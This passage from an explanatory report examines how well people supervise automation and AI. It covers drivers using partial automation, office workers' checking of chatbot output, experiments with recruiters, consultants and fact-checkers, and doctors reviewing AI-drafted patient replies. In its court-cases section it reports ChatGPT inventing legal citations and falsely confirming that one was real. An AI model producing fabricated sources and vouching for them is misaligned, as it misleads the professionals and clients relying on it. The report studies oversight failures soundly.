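The same problem affects a widely quoted figure. In a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS reported that the first ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. According to Reagan's later analysis, the odds of their doing so were 17 times as high as when they drove without automation, and about ten times as high as in their first two weeks with Pilot Assist. Either way, the estimate comes from a single hour of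 driving, in which the drivers had their hands off the wheel for less than four minutes.

The frequent highway drivers provide more data, and they were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that people who drive a lot where the system works well may relax sooner. These drivers' training had also emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier drivers had heard more about its limits. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat. That would inflate the difference between driving with and without it, but it would still mean that they trusted the system to keep them safe while they were distracted.

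Drivers can eat a sandwich and still watch the road, so measures of gaze are useful too. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, a study by MIT researchers, examined 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Tesla's Autopilot, another partial system. Glances away from the road were longer while Autopilot was on. But the researchers, quoted in CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021), cautioned that looking away is not automatically inattention, and that nobody knows how much attention is enough when the car is helping.

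*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), however, cites a pooled analysis in which drivers who had instructions or a motive to watch the traffic were more aware of it with automation than without, since they did not also have to drive. Automation can evidently free attention for watching traffic, but in everyday use many drivers turn that attention to something else.

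### Do attention reminders work?

Most partly automated cars remind drivers to pay attention when they seem to have stopped. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people, all new to partial automation, as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

Each reminder started with a flashing light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. A driver who did nothing for up to 15 seconds got a red icon and a tone, then more tones. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

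Drivers soon learned the timing of the reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds around the first-stage reminders, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than they had in the first week. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

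Drivers gamed the reminders to some extent, which was easy because Tesla's Autopilot judged attention at the time by the turning force on the steering wheel. Around half of the first-stage reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough. A driver reading a phone could stop a reminder by nudging the wheel, and in 126 cases drivers used a knee or another part of the body. The president of IIHS said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if people learn from the car that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

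The harsher penalty seems to have worked better. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But 12 of the 16 lockouts happened to a single driver, so the drop mostly reflects one person's change in behavior, and ten of the 14 drivers never had a lockout. Mueller's team also had no comparison group without reminders. Drivers who got used to Autopilot without reminders might have become much less attentive than these drivers did. If so, even reminders that people game would be worth having.

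Cars and the systems that monitor their drivers have changed since these trials. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers new to the car. An eye-tracking camera is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, which a driver can satisfy with a knee, but it still cannot detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it.

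### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo's robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and IIHS reported in 2026 that they crash less often than human drivers. Waymo employs remote assistants to answer queries from cars in confusing situations, such as a blocked lane, but the cars still do the driving. Tesla began its own robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat.

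Tesla's monitor had much the same task as Uber's operator, but had no steering wheel or pedals. A remote assistant instead answers requests for help and doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, so boredom matters less. But the assistant can help only when the software detects that it needs help. In Tempe, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian for more than four seconds without alerting anyone, so a remote assistant would have learned of the problem too late, however attentive they were.

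Waymo has mostly stopped depending on people for anything that has to happen within seconds, so its low crash rate is not evidence that people have become better at watching cars.

### How this differs from office work

People who supervise AI in offices usually have much more time to react. A recruiter can look away from a list of applicants for ten seconds without missing anything.

In other ways, the drivers' job was easier than that of a developer supervising AI agents. Each driver watched one vehicle doing a task they had done for years, and a car drifting out of its lane is obvious to anyone who looks. A developer may have several agents running at once, and a faulty change to a program can look the same as a sound one.

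Physical danger also gave drivers a reason to stay alert, but Google's volunteers still napped on the freeway. In Tempe, the danger fell mainly on someone else, and the operator was not injured. Office supervisors are usually in a similar position, because an unchecked error often harms a customer or an applicant they never meet.

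## Do office staff check what AI tools give them?

About half of American employees use AI at work, but most of them don't use it every day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% used it at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it every day. A year earlier, the figures were 45% and 10% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). In February 2026, 28% used it at least a few times a week (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*).

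Gallup's estimates are fairly reliable because it recruits its panel at random instead of taking volunteers. Its February survey of 23,717 people had a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, according to O'Brien and Sanders (2026), writing for the Associated Press. Other estimates differ somewhat; the human resources association SHRM puts AI use at 41% of workers in *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026).

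The share of US businesses that use AI is lower, at a quarter, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though it is more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. This measure counts a corner shop the same as a bank, and it can miss employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

An employee who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report is supervising the chatbot, and is often the only person doing so. Someone who uses a chatbot this way twice a month has few chances to learn how often it is wrong.

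### How often people say they check

The largest survey on checking AI output is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of whom had jobs, and was conducted online between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, which paid for the research together with KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. They say they worked independently.

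One question was how often employees had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. About 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The report's summary combines the last two groups when it states that two in three employees (66%) rely on AI output without evaluating it. That figure includes people who skipped a single check as well as people who never check anything, so it doesn't show how many do this habitually.

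In answer to another question, 56% of employees said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always before using it. The two results are compatible. At least a fifth of the respondents must belong to both groups, presumably because they usually check but sometimes don't.

The survey also found that 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 31% had done so at least sometimes. These figures come closer to measuring failed supervision, but people can only report mistakes that someone discovered. Gillespie and her co-authors add that respondents may have understated their bad habits to look better, even though the survey was anonymous.

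About 53% of employees were willing to rely on AI at work. In a statistical model of employees whose organisations use AI, those who trusted it more engaged with it less critically (coefficient −0.24), while those who knew more about AI engaged more critically (0.41). Employees under more strain also reported more complacent use (correlation 0.31), which is consistent with employees skipping checks because they lack time. These associations do not establish cause.

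Trust in AI can fall even as more employees use it. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI rose from 54% to 67% in two years, while their average trust in it fell from 4.5 to 4.3.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

People's expectations of AI on a particular task may matter more than their general opinion of it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described about three real tasks, for a total of 936 usable examples. For each task, participants rated from one to five their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the result. When asked whether they had done any critical thinking, they answered yes for 59% of the tasks.

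Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of critical thinking. For example, a task with an even chance of receiving some critical thought would have about a one-in-three chance if that confidence were one point higher. Each extra point of people's confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output with about 36% higher odds. General trust in generative AI made no difference once the statistical model included these ratings.

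Confidence in AI may make people careless, but the correlation has other possible explanations. People who skip checks find fewer errors, so they may stay confident because they don't check. Or the task may be easy, in which case trusting the tool may be sensible. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional knew it could do this easily, "so I just never thought about it".

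The study counts setting a goal and rewriting a prompt as critical thinking, not only checking the AI's output, so participants could say they had thought critically without verifying any facts. They were also fairly young, with 72% under 35. Six of the seven authors worked at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, but this is probably not a serious worry because the findings don't make these products look good.

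Participants' written explanations help separate the reasons for a missed error. Of the 319 participants, 83 described trusting or relying on the AI, and 55 said the task was trivial. Another 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they did not know the subject. Lack of time came up in 44 answers, including one from a sales representative with a daily quota who did not "have much room to ponder over the result". These counts depend on what people thought to mention, so they are better evidence that each reason exists than of how common it is.

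Eleven participants said checking was not their job. One wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team. This works if those colleagues know nobody else is checking. If they assume the writer has already read the text carefully, an error can pass through several people without anyone looking for it.

AI also saves less effort on checking than on most other kinds of thinking. Participants said it reduced the effort of understanding and organising information in 79% of the relevant examples, but the effort of evaluating quality in only 55%. In 16%, they said evaluating took more effort than before.

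### Why the surveys of 2026 seem to disagree

Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés, ran two surveys of workers. In April 2026, a trade magazine printed a press release about one of them under the headline *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). Four months later, O'Bannon (2026) reported the other in *Workplace Trust in AI*, which found that 97% of workers put human judgement before AI.

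Two other software companies, GoTo and WalkMe, published surveys that year. Davison (2026) describes GoTo's in *Is AI making employees less able?*, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes WalkMe's in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*.

| Sponsor and its business | Respondents | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Now, résumé software | 1,012 US workers, December 2025 | How they review AI output before using it | 40% every time, 25% most of the time, 17% only when something seems off, 18% usually trust it as it is |
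| Resume Now, résumé software | More than 1,000 US workers, published August 2026 | Their default first step in a work decision | 74% own judgement, 23% colleagues or managers, 3% AI |
| GoTo, communications and IT support software | 2,500 employees and IT leaders in several countries | Whether they had used AI content they suspected was poor or wrong | 43% of employees had |
| WalkMe, software that guides staff through other programs | 2,037 US workers | Whether they feel confident using AI, and whether it works first time | 90% feel confident, 24.6% say it works first time |

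The two Resume Now results can both be true, because one is about checking and the other is about where people turn first. An accountant might decide on her own how to handle a late payment, then ask ChatGPT to draft the letter and send it unread. She would count towards both the 97% and the third who seldom check.

Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* gets that third by adding the 18% who usually trust the output to the 17% who review it only when something seems off, and it describes both groups as checking rarely or occasionally. The second group must at least glance at the output to notice that something seems off.

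It is also unclear who answered the question about reviewing AI output. In the same survey, 59% of respondents had not used AI tools for work, yet the four answers to this question add up to 100%. If only the users answered, the results come from about 400 people and have a margin of error of around five points. If everyone answered, most of the replies came from people who had no AI output to review.

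Sampling can change results even more than wording. TechIntelPro, summarising Resume Now's research in December 2025, reported that 97% of workers had asked ChatGPT for advice instead of their manager. In another survey, 59% of respondents had never used AI for work, so the two samples can hardly represent the same population. The earlier survey, which produced the 97% figure, probably included far more people who already used ChatGPT. Resume Now ran eight surveys in 2025, each with 800 to 1,200 respondents.

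Resume Now found its December 2025 respondents through Pollfish, a quick and cheap service that recruits people while they use mobile apps. GCheck, a company that sells background checks, used Pollfish to survey 1,500 workers within 16 hours in April 2026, and half of them finished in under five minutes. Lee's participants took 43 minutes on average and had to describe real tasks. A stated margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, so it doesn't correct for any differences between people who answer surveys inside an app and other workers.

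Sponsors can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which result to put first in the press release. GCheck sells checks on workers, so it benefits from reporting that employers had not tested the AI skills of 64% of workers. GoTo's survey led to advice that companies should invest in training and practical AI tools. Resume Now mainly gains publicity, which it can get whether the headline is about careless or careful workers.

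GoTo's 43% is the most informative of these results for studying attention, because these employees noticed that something might be wrong and used the content anyway. They may have been in a hurry, since 60% of employees felt pressure to use AI to be more productive, or they may have judged the content good enough.

Some surveys ask people about others' lapses, which is less embarrassing than admitting their own. *AI Slop Crisis*, a press release from the careers company Resume.org, reported that seven in ten managers see recurring errors from their staff's use of AI. The share of workers who make such errors could be much lower, because each manager watches several people. If 14% of workers made them, a manager with eight staff would have about a 70% chance of having at least one such worker on the team.

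Most users say they usually check AI output when surveys ask them directly. In Resume Now's survey, 65% said they review it every time or most of the time, and in Gillespie's, 56% said they verify it that often. Neither figure measures how carefully they check.

### Court cases that never existed

Some failures to check AI output appear in court records. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a New York federal court, two lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

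Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. He had tried to check one of them by asking ChatGPT itself whether it was real, and the reply was yes. His mistake came mainly from not understanding the tool. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited because he trusted Schwartz.

Consultants have made similar mistakes. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the roughly A$440,000 the Australian government had paid it for a report. A researcher at the University of Sydney had found that the published report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte replaced it with a corrected version that disclosed the use of AI.

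These cases are valuable because they happened in real work, where the people responsible had professional reputations to protect. Checking a citation is also easier than judging a legal argument. Yet only 23 of Lee's 319 participants mentioned checking the sources an AI had cited, although many may have received answers that cited no sources.

Such cases show that lapses happen, but not how often. Suppose a court finds ten filings with invented citations in a year. If AI tools had put invented citations into 20 drafts, lawyers caught half of them before filing, but if the tools had put them into 2,000, lawyers caught 99.5%. Nobody records the drafts that lawyers correct, so the court can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

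The court will also miss some of the bad filings. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up citations, but no opposing side checks an internal memo or a market analysis. A rise in the number of cases would also be hard to interpret, because lawyers might be getting more careless, more of them might be using AI, or judges might be checking more often.

### What adoption and trust can say about attention

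Adoption figures show how many people could miss an AI's mistakes, but not how many mistakes they catch. In a company of 1,000 employees that matched Gallup's latest figures, 160 would use AI every day. If each of them used five AI outputs a day, and one output in fifty contained a serious error, they would face 16 serious errors daily. About 11 of those would get through if staff caught 30% of them, compared with one or two if they caught 90%.

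Surveys of trust in AI don't measure how carefully people check its output. A good supervisor should be somewhat wary of a tool that makes mistakes, although HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* treats it as a problem that 76% of Americans trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, while more than a quarter of employed adults use AI for work projects. Distrust is worrying when people don't check, as with GoTo's respondents who used content they suspected was wrong.

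People's confidence in their own judgement is also an unreliable substitute for a test. In February 2026, Resume Now asked 1,006 US workers whether they could recognise AI-written text and then tested them. According to Trade and Industry Development's *74% of Workers Think They Can Spot AI-Generated Content*, 48% got it wrong. A survey of confidence alone would have made them look much more capable, though recognising who wrote a text is a different skill from finding mistakes in it. None of these surveys tested office staff with planted errors, so none measures what share of errors they catch.

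## Does a more accurate AI make its supervisor less careful?

An AI that makes fewer mistakes gives its supervisor less reason to check. If checking drops faster than the mistakes do, more mistakes get through, and a company that buys a better system ends up with worse decisions. In the 1993 flight simulations, people who had other work to do neglected a machine that performed consistently. Economists argue that results could get worse even if the supervisor has nothing else to do and correctly calculates how much checking is worthwhile.

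### How a better machine can make a worse team

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 2022) sets out the argument as a small mathematical model. A recruiter must decide whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. A machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores follow a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a is the machine's precision. At a = 1, both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the machine is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

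If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

P = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the machine at no cost, or check the candidate herself at a cost C, a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to her. A check always gives the right answer, so checking is worth 1 − C to her. If she follows the machine, she is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. She therefore does better by checking only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

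Suppose C is 0.2, so that she checks unless she is more than 80% sure. She hires without checking when the score is above a threshold t, and rejects without checking when it is below 1 − t, where

t / (1 − t) = 4^(1/(a−1))

The 4 is the odds of 80% to 20%. The team makes an error when a bad candidate scores above t or a good one scores below 1 − t, which happens at a rate of (1 − t)^a. A machine deciding alone would hire everyone who scored above one half, with an error rate of (1/2)^a.

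| Precision a | Errors by the machine alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Machine's errors she catches | Errors by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 90% | 96% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 84% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 70% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6% | 61% | 1.2% |

When the second machine replaces the first, the machine's error rate falls from 35% to 25%, but the team's error rate nearly triples. The team's error rate peaks at about 4.4%, when the machine's is roughly 20%. If the machine becomes more accurate than that, the team improves again because there are so few errors to catch, even though the recruiter catches a smaller share of them.

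The results depend heavily on the assumption that checking is perfect. If it is, a team with a useless machine makes no mistakes, because the recruiter checks everyone. The team also never does worse than the machine alone, and a recruiter who underrates the machine does no harm by checking more. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real checks are fallible. He argues that the team's performance would still dip when the machine is moderately accurate, but that a team with a useless machine would no longer match a team with a perfect one.

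Despite the paper's title, the recruiter in this model checks less by choice, not because her attention lapses. With the second machine, she makes about 30 fewer checks per 100 candidates and 2.6 more errors. The model equates the effort of one check with a fifth of an error, so the effort she saves is equivalent to about six errors. This outweighs the 2.6 errors she adds and leaves her better off, though her employer may be worse off.

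### The recruiter experiment

To test the prediction, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelancing platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so he knew how well each applicant had scored.

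He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three had AIs that were right in about 75%, about 85% and more than 99% of cases respectively, and he told each group how accurate its AI was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each one, and the AI appeared from the fifth onwards. The results below come from the last 32 applications, exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and are adjusted for differences between the groups.

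| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the worse AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the better AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence is a little stronger on the ten-point score, which rewards people for confidence when they are right and penalises it when they are wrong. Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

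The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other groups, while those with the better AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the worse AI slowed recruiters down, but there is little sign that the better one made them hastier than they would have been alone. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and the number of clicks hardly differed between groups, so those with the worse AI probably spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

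Recruiters with the better AI followed 74% of its recommendations and made correct decisions 74.4% of the time, which implies that they overrode about half of its errors and about a fifth of its correct recommendations. The same calculation for the worse AI implies that recruiters overrode around 95% of its errors and nearly a third of its correct recommendations. It is hard to believe that people who were right only 72% of the time unaided could catch 95% of an AI's errors, so some of these figures may be wrong, perhaps because of how the study counted a recommendation as followed.

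The worse AI mostly helped experienced recruiters, raising their share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, compared with less than half a point for inexperienced recruiters. Experienced recruiters gained less than inexperienced ones from the perfect AI, probably because they more often trusted their own judgement over the AI's. The groups were small, and the estimates are imprecise.

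### Would the AI have done better alone?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the behavioural economist Jason Collins (2024) compares the recruiters' accuracy with that of the AI alone, a comparison the original paper does not discuss. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time, so their interventions lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Recruiters with the worse AI were right about 75% of the time, the same as that AI would have been without them. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

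His comparison also undermines the model, in which a team always does at least as well as its machine. Even the recruiters with the perfect AI, who knew it was almost never wrong, overrode about one in seven of its recommendations and were nearly always wrong to do so. On average, then, they relied on the AI too little. More effort might have made their decisions worse, unless they had learned which recommendations to doubt.

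Collins also objects to the wording of the instructions. They described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and said the company was "very pleased" with its choices. They described the worse AI as performing "well" and making "some mistakes", and said the company was "pleased". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording rather than to the accuracy figures of 85% and 75%. Practice would not have taught them much about the difference, because in eight rounds the worse AI would make two mistakes on average and the better one 1.2.

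If the wording was responsible, an employer could install the better AI, describe it modestly, and keep its staff alert. To test this, Collins suggests an experiment that mixes the descriptions. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear again, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

Nobody seems to have run that experiment. The study is apparently still a working paper, since *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent look back at it from Dell'Acqua's own HBS AI Institute, cites the 2022 version. The article calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time people spent but too strong for their accuracy.

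### When nothing marks the doubtful answers

In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter can tell from the score how doubtful each case is, so she can check only the cases that score near the middle. A chatbot's wrong answers usually sound as confident as its right ones. This mattered in a larger experiment that Dell'Acqua later helped run, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The researchers gave some of them GPT-4, others GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it, and the rest no AI.

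About half the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 was good at these tasks. Consultants with AI completed 12% more of them than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated more than 30% higher.

The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet that looked complete. The notes contained details that changed how to read the spreadsheet, and GPT-4 got the answer wrong if someone simply pasted everything in.

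| Consultants | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting guidance | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

These consultants were working in their own field, and their results counted towards their annual bonuses. Those with the AI could have ignored it and solved the case themselves, as most of those without it did. Those who also received guidance on prompting did worse than those who had only the AI, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

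The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer, and they gave higher marks to recommendations that consultants had written with AI, including the wrong ones. A manager who reviews such work for coherence would therefore get less warning of a mistake than if the consultants had worked without AI.

It is less certain that the consultants stopped paying attention. GPT-4 drafts text quickly, so some of the time they saved must have been writing time. Some consultants may have read the interview notes properly and then found the AI's argument convincing. The researchers picked the case because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the average loss of 19 percentage points doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. A newer model might well solve this case.

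The experiment suggests how a better AI could cause harm, although it did not compare a better AI with a worse one. The researchers designed the two kinds of task to be about equally complex, and argue that users cannot easily tell in advance which kind an AI will get wrong. Someone who has watched an AI do well on one kind therefore has little reason to start checking its work on the other.

### Less effort without worse decisions

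Economists say that AI advice crowds out effort when people who receive it gather less information of their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured both the loss of effort and its consequences. The researchers paid people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search. Most versions of the task also showed the probability that the statement was true, which the researchers derived from GPT-4o and adjusted to match how often such statements really were true.

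When people could see this probability for every statement, they consulted outside sources for 63% of statements, down from 69% without it, and spent about 45 seconds on each instead of 48. Yet they were right more often, 72.3% of the time compared with 68.9%. The researchers estimated how accurate people would have been if they had relied only on their own information, and found that the reduced effort had barely lowered this accuracy, except on statements that the AI rated as very probably false, where it fell by about three percentage points.

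The damage was small because people mostly saved effort where it was least needed. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain about it than when it gave a probability of 50%. If anything, they still relied on the AI too little, since they would have done better to follow it whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people overrating their own information, whereas radiologists seem to rely too little on AI advice because they distrust it.

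This experiment also tests whether a more accurate AI leads to worse results. The test uses a curve showing the share of correct answers at each probability the AI gave. A more accurate AI gives fewer answers near 50% and more near 0% or 100%. If the curve bends upwards at both ends, that shift can only raise average accuracy. If the curve sags somewhere because people stop checking too soon, a more accurate AI can lower average accuracy. The researchers found that the curve bent upwards, with no evidence of a sag.

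In August 2026 they used the same curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web search. People who saw its assessments should be right 83% of the time, up from 74% with GPT-4o. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time, so having people judge every statement would lower accuracy. The best arrangement would leave about 14% of statements to people and let Sol decide the rest, for an accuracy of 86.7%. These predictions assume that people respond to a stated probability of 90% the same way whichever AI gives it, so they don't account for any carelessness caused by a better AI's reputation, which is what Dell'Acqua was looking for.

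### Why the theories disagree

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, offer a theory that helps explain why less effort did so little harm here. They assume that people can check a little or a lot, and that the effort checking takes depends on how much uncertainty it removes. For questions with two possible answers, such as true or false, they prove that AI advice can never lower the average quality of decisions.

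Suppose someone checks until they are 90% sure. They end up 90% sure whether they start at 50% or the AI's advice has already brought them to 70%. If the advice makes them 95% sure, they don't check at all, but they are still better informed than they would have been alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiter, however, can only choose between a fixed amount of effort that makes her completely certain and no checking at all. When advice makes her 85% sure and she stops checking, she replaces a perfect answer with one that is right 85% of the time.

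Real checking usually falls somewhere between all-or-nothing and freely adjustable effort. A recruiter can skim a CV or read it twice, but a phone call to a former employer is closer to all or nothing. The recruiters in the experiment answered a yes-or-no question and could read as much or as little as they liked. The theory gives no reason to expect a more informative AI to make their decisions worse under those conditions, which is another reason to be cautious about the small gap in accuracy.

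Chen and colleagues show that when there are three or more possibilities, advice can do harm even if checking is flexible. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 points to the 10% of patients who are severely ill, 1 point to the 30% who are mildly ill, and minus 3 points to the other 60%, who have a condition that makes it harmful. Without AI, the doctor orders some tests and makes decisions worth 0.36 points per patient on average, or 0.12 after subtracting 0.24 for the tests.

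Now an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients and stops testing the rest, because testing them would bring less benefit than it costs. Decisions are worth 0.30 points per patient, about 18% less than before, because nobody finds the mildly ill patients whom treatment would have helped. The doctor is still better off overall, because the saving on tests is larger than this loss.

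The AI in this example makes no mistakes, but it causes harm because it answers one part of the question so well that the doctor stops looking into the rest. Chen and colleagues also prove that wherever such harm is possible, there is a way to make the advice steadily more informative so that decisions first get worse and then better, much as in Dell'Acqua's model.

### When is it a mistake to check less?

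Checking less is sensible when the supervisor's judgement is worse than the AI's and she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. A recruiter who was right 72% of the time should have followed the AI, which was right 85% of the time, and saved 19 seconds per application. Her employer might still want her involved, for instance because applicants learn to write CVs that the software scores highly. But then she should spend her time looking for that kind of trickery and let the AI assess the candidates' mathematical ability.

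The fact-checkers sensibly spent less effort on the cases where the AI was least likely to be wrong. When GPT-4o put the chances at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their effort helped there. To do the same, the consultants would have needed a similar warning about the brand case, which GPT-4 did not give.

A supervisor may also make a choice that is reasonable for her but bad for others. Suppose that in Dell'Acqua's model a wrong decision costs the employer ten times as much as it costs the recruiter. With the machine of precision 3, the recruiter checks 26% of candidates, and 3.7% of decisions are wrong. The employer would want her to check 67%, which would cut wrong decisions to 0.2%. She has not misjudged the machine or lost concentration, so reminding her to pay attention would not help much.

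Employers can encourage checking by paying for accurate results, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a check takes 50 cents' worth of an employee's effort and always finds the error. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, a bonus of $2 for each correct result is enough to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong once in a hundred times, the bonus must be $50, and at once in a thousand it must be $500. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that when pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This hardly matters for minor errors such as a misspelt invoice, which aren't worth $500 to prevent, but it matters a lot when the one error in a thousand could kill a patient.

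Paying people for correct answers doesn't fully restore independent judgement either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people paid this way overrode wrong advice more often. They were also somewhat more willing to admit they didn't know, but still less willing than people who had received no advice.

An employer can instead reward the checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of employees who hand work to AI to show that such a reward narrows the range of employees whose work gets worse when they delegate. The reward helps most when employees are moderately good at spotting errors but otherwise have little reason to look for them. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. But they also made the work more mentally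 demanding, so people completed fewer tasks, and some relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were.

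## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Medicine allows better tests of supervision than office work does. Hospitals usually find out eventually whether a patient had cancer, so researchers can count the errors that clinicians let through. Clinicians also have years of training, and their mistakes can kill people, which ought to make them careful.

### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors in the United States often spend their evenings answering messages that patients send through online portals. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor then sends the draft, edits it or writes a new reply.

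PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and others that tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

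At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. So an edited message is weak evidence that the doctor checked the part that mattered.

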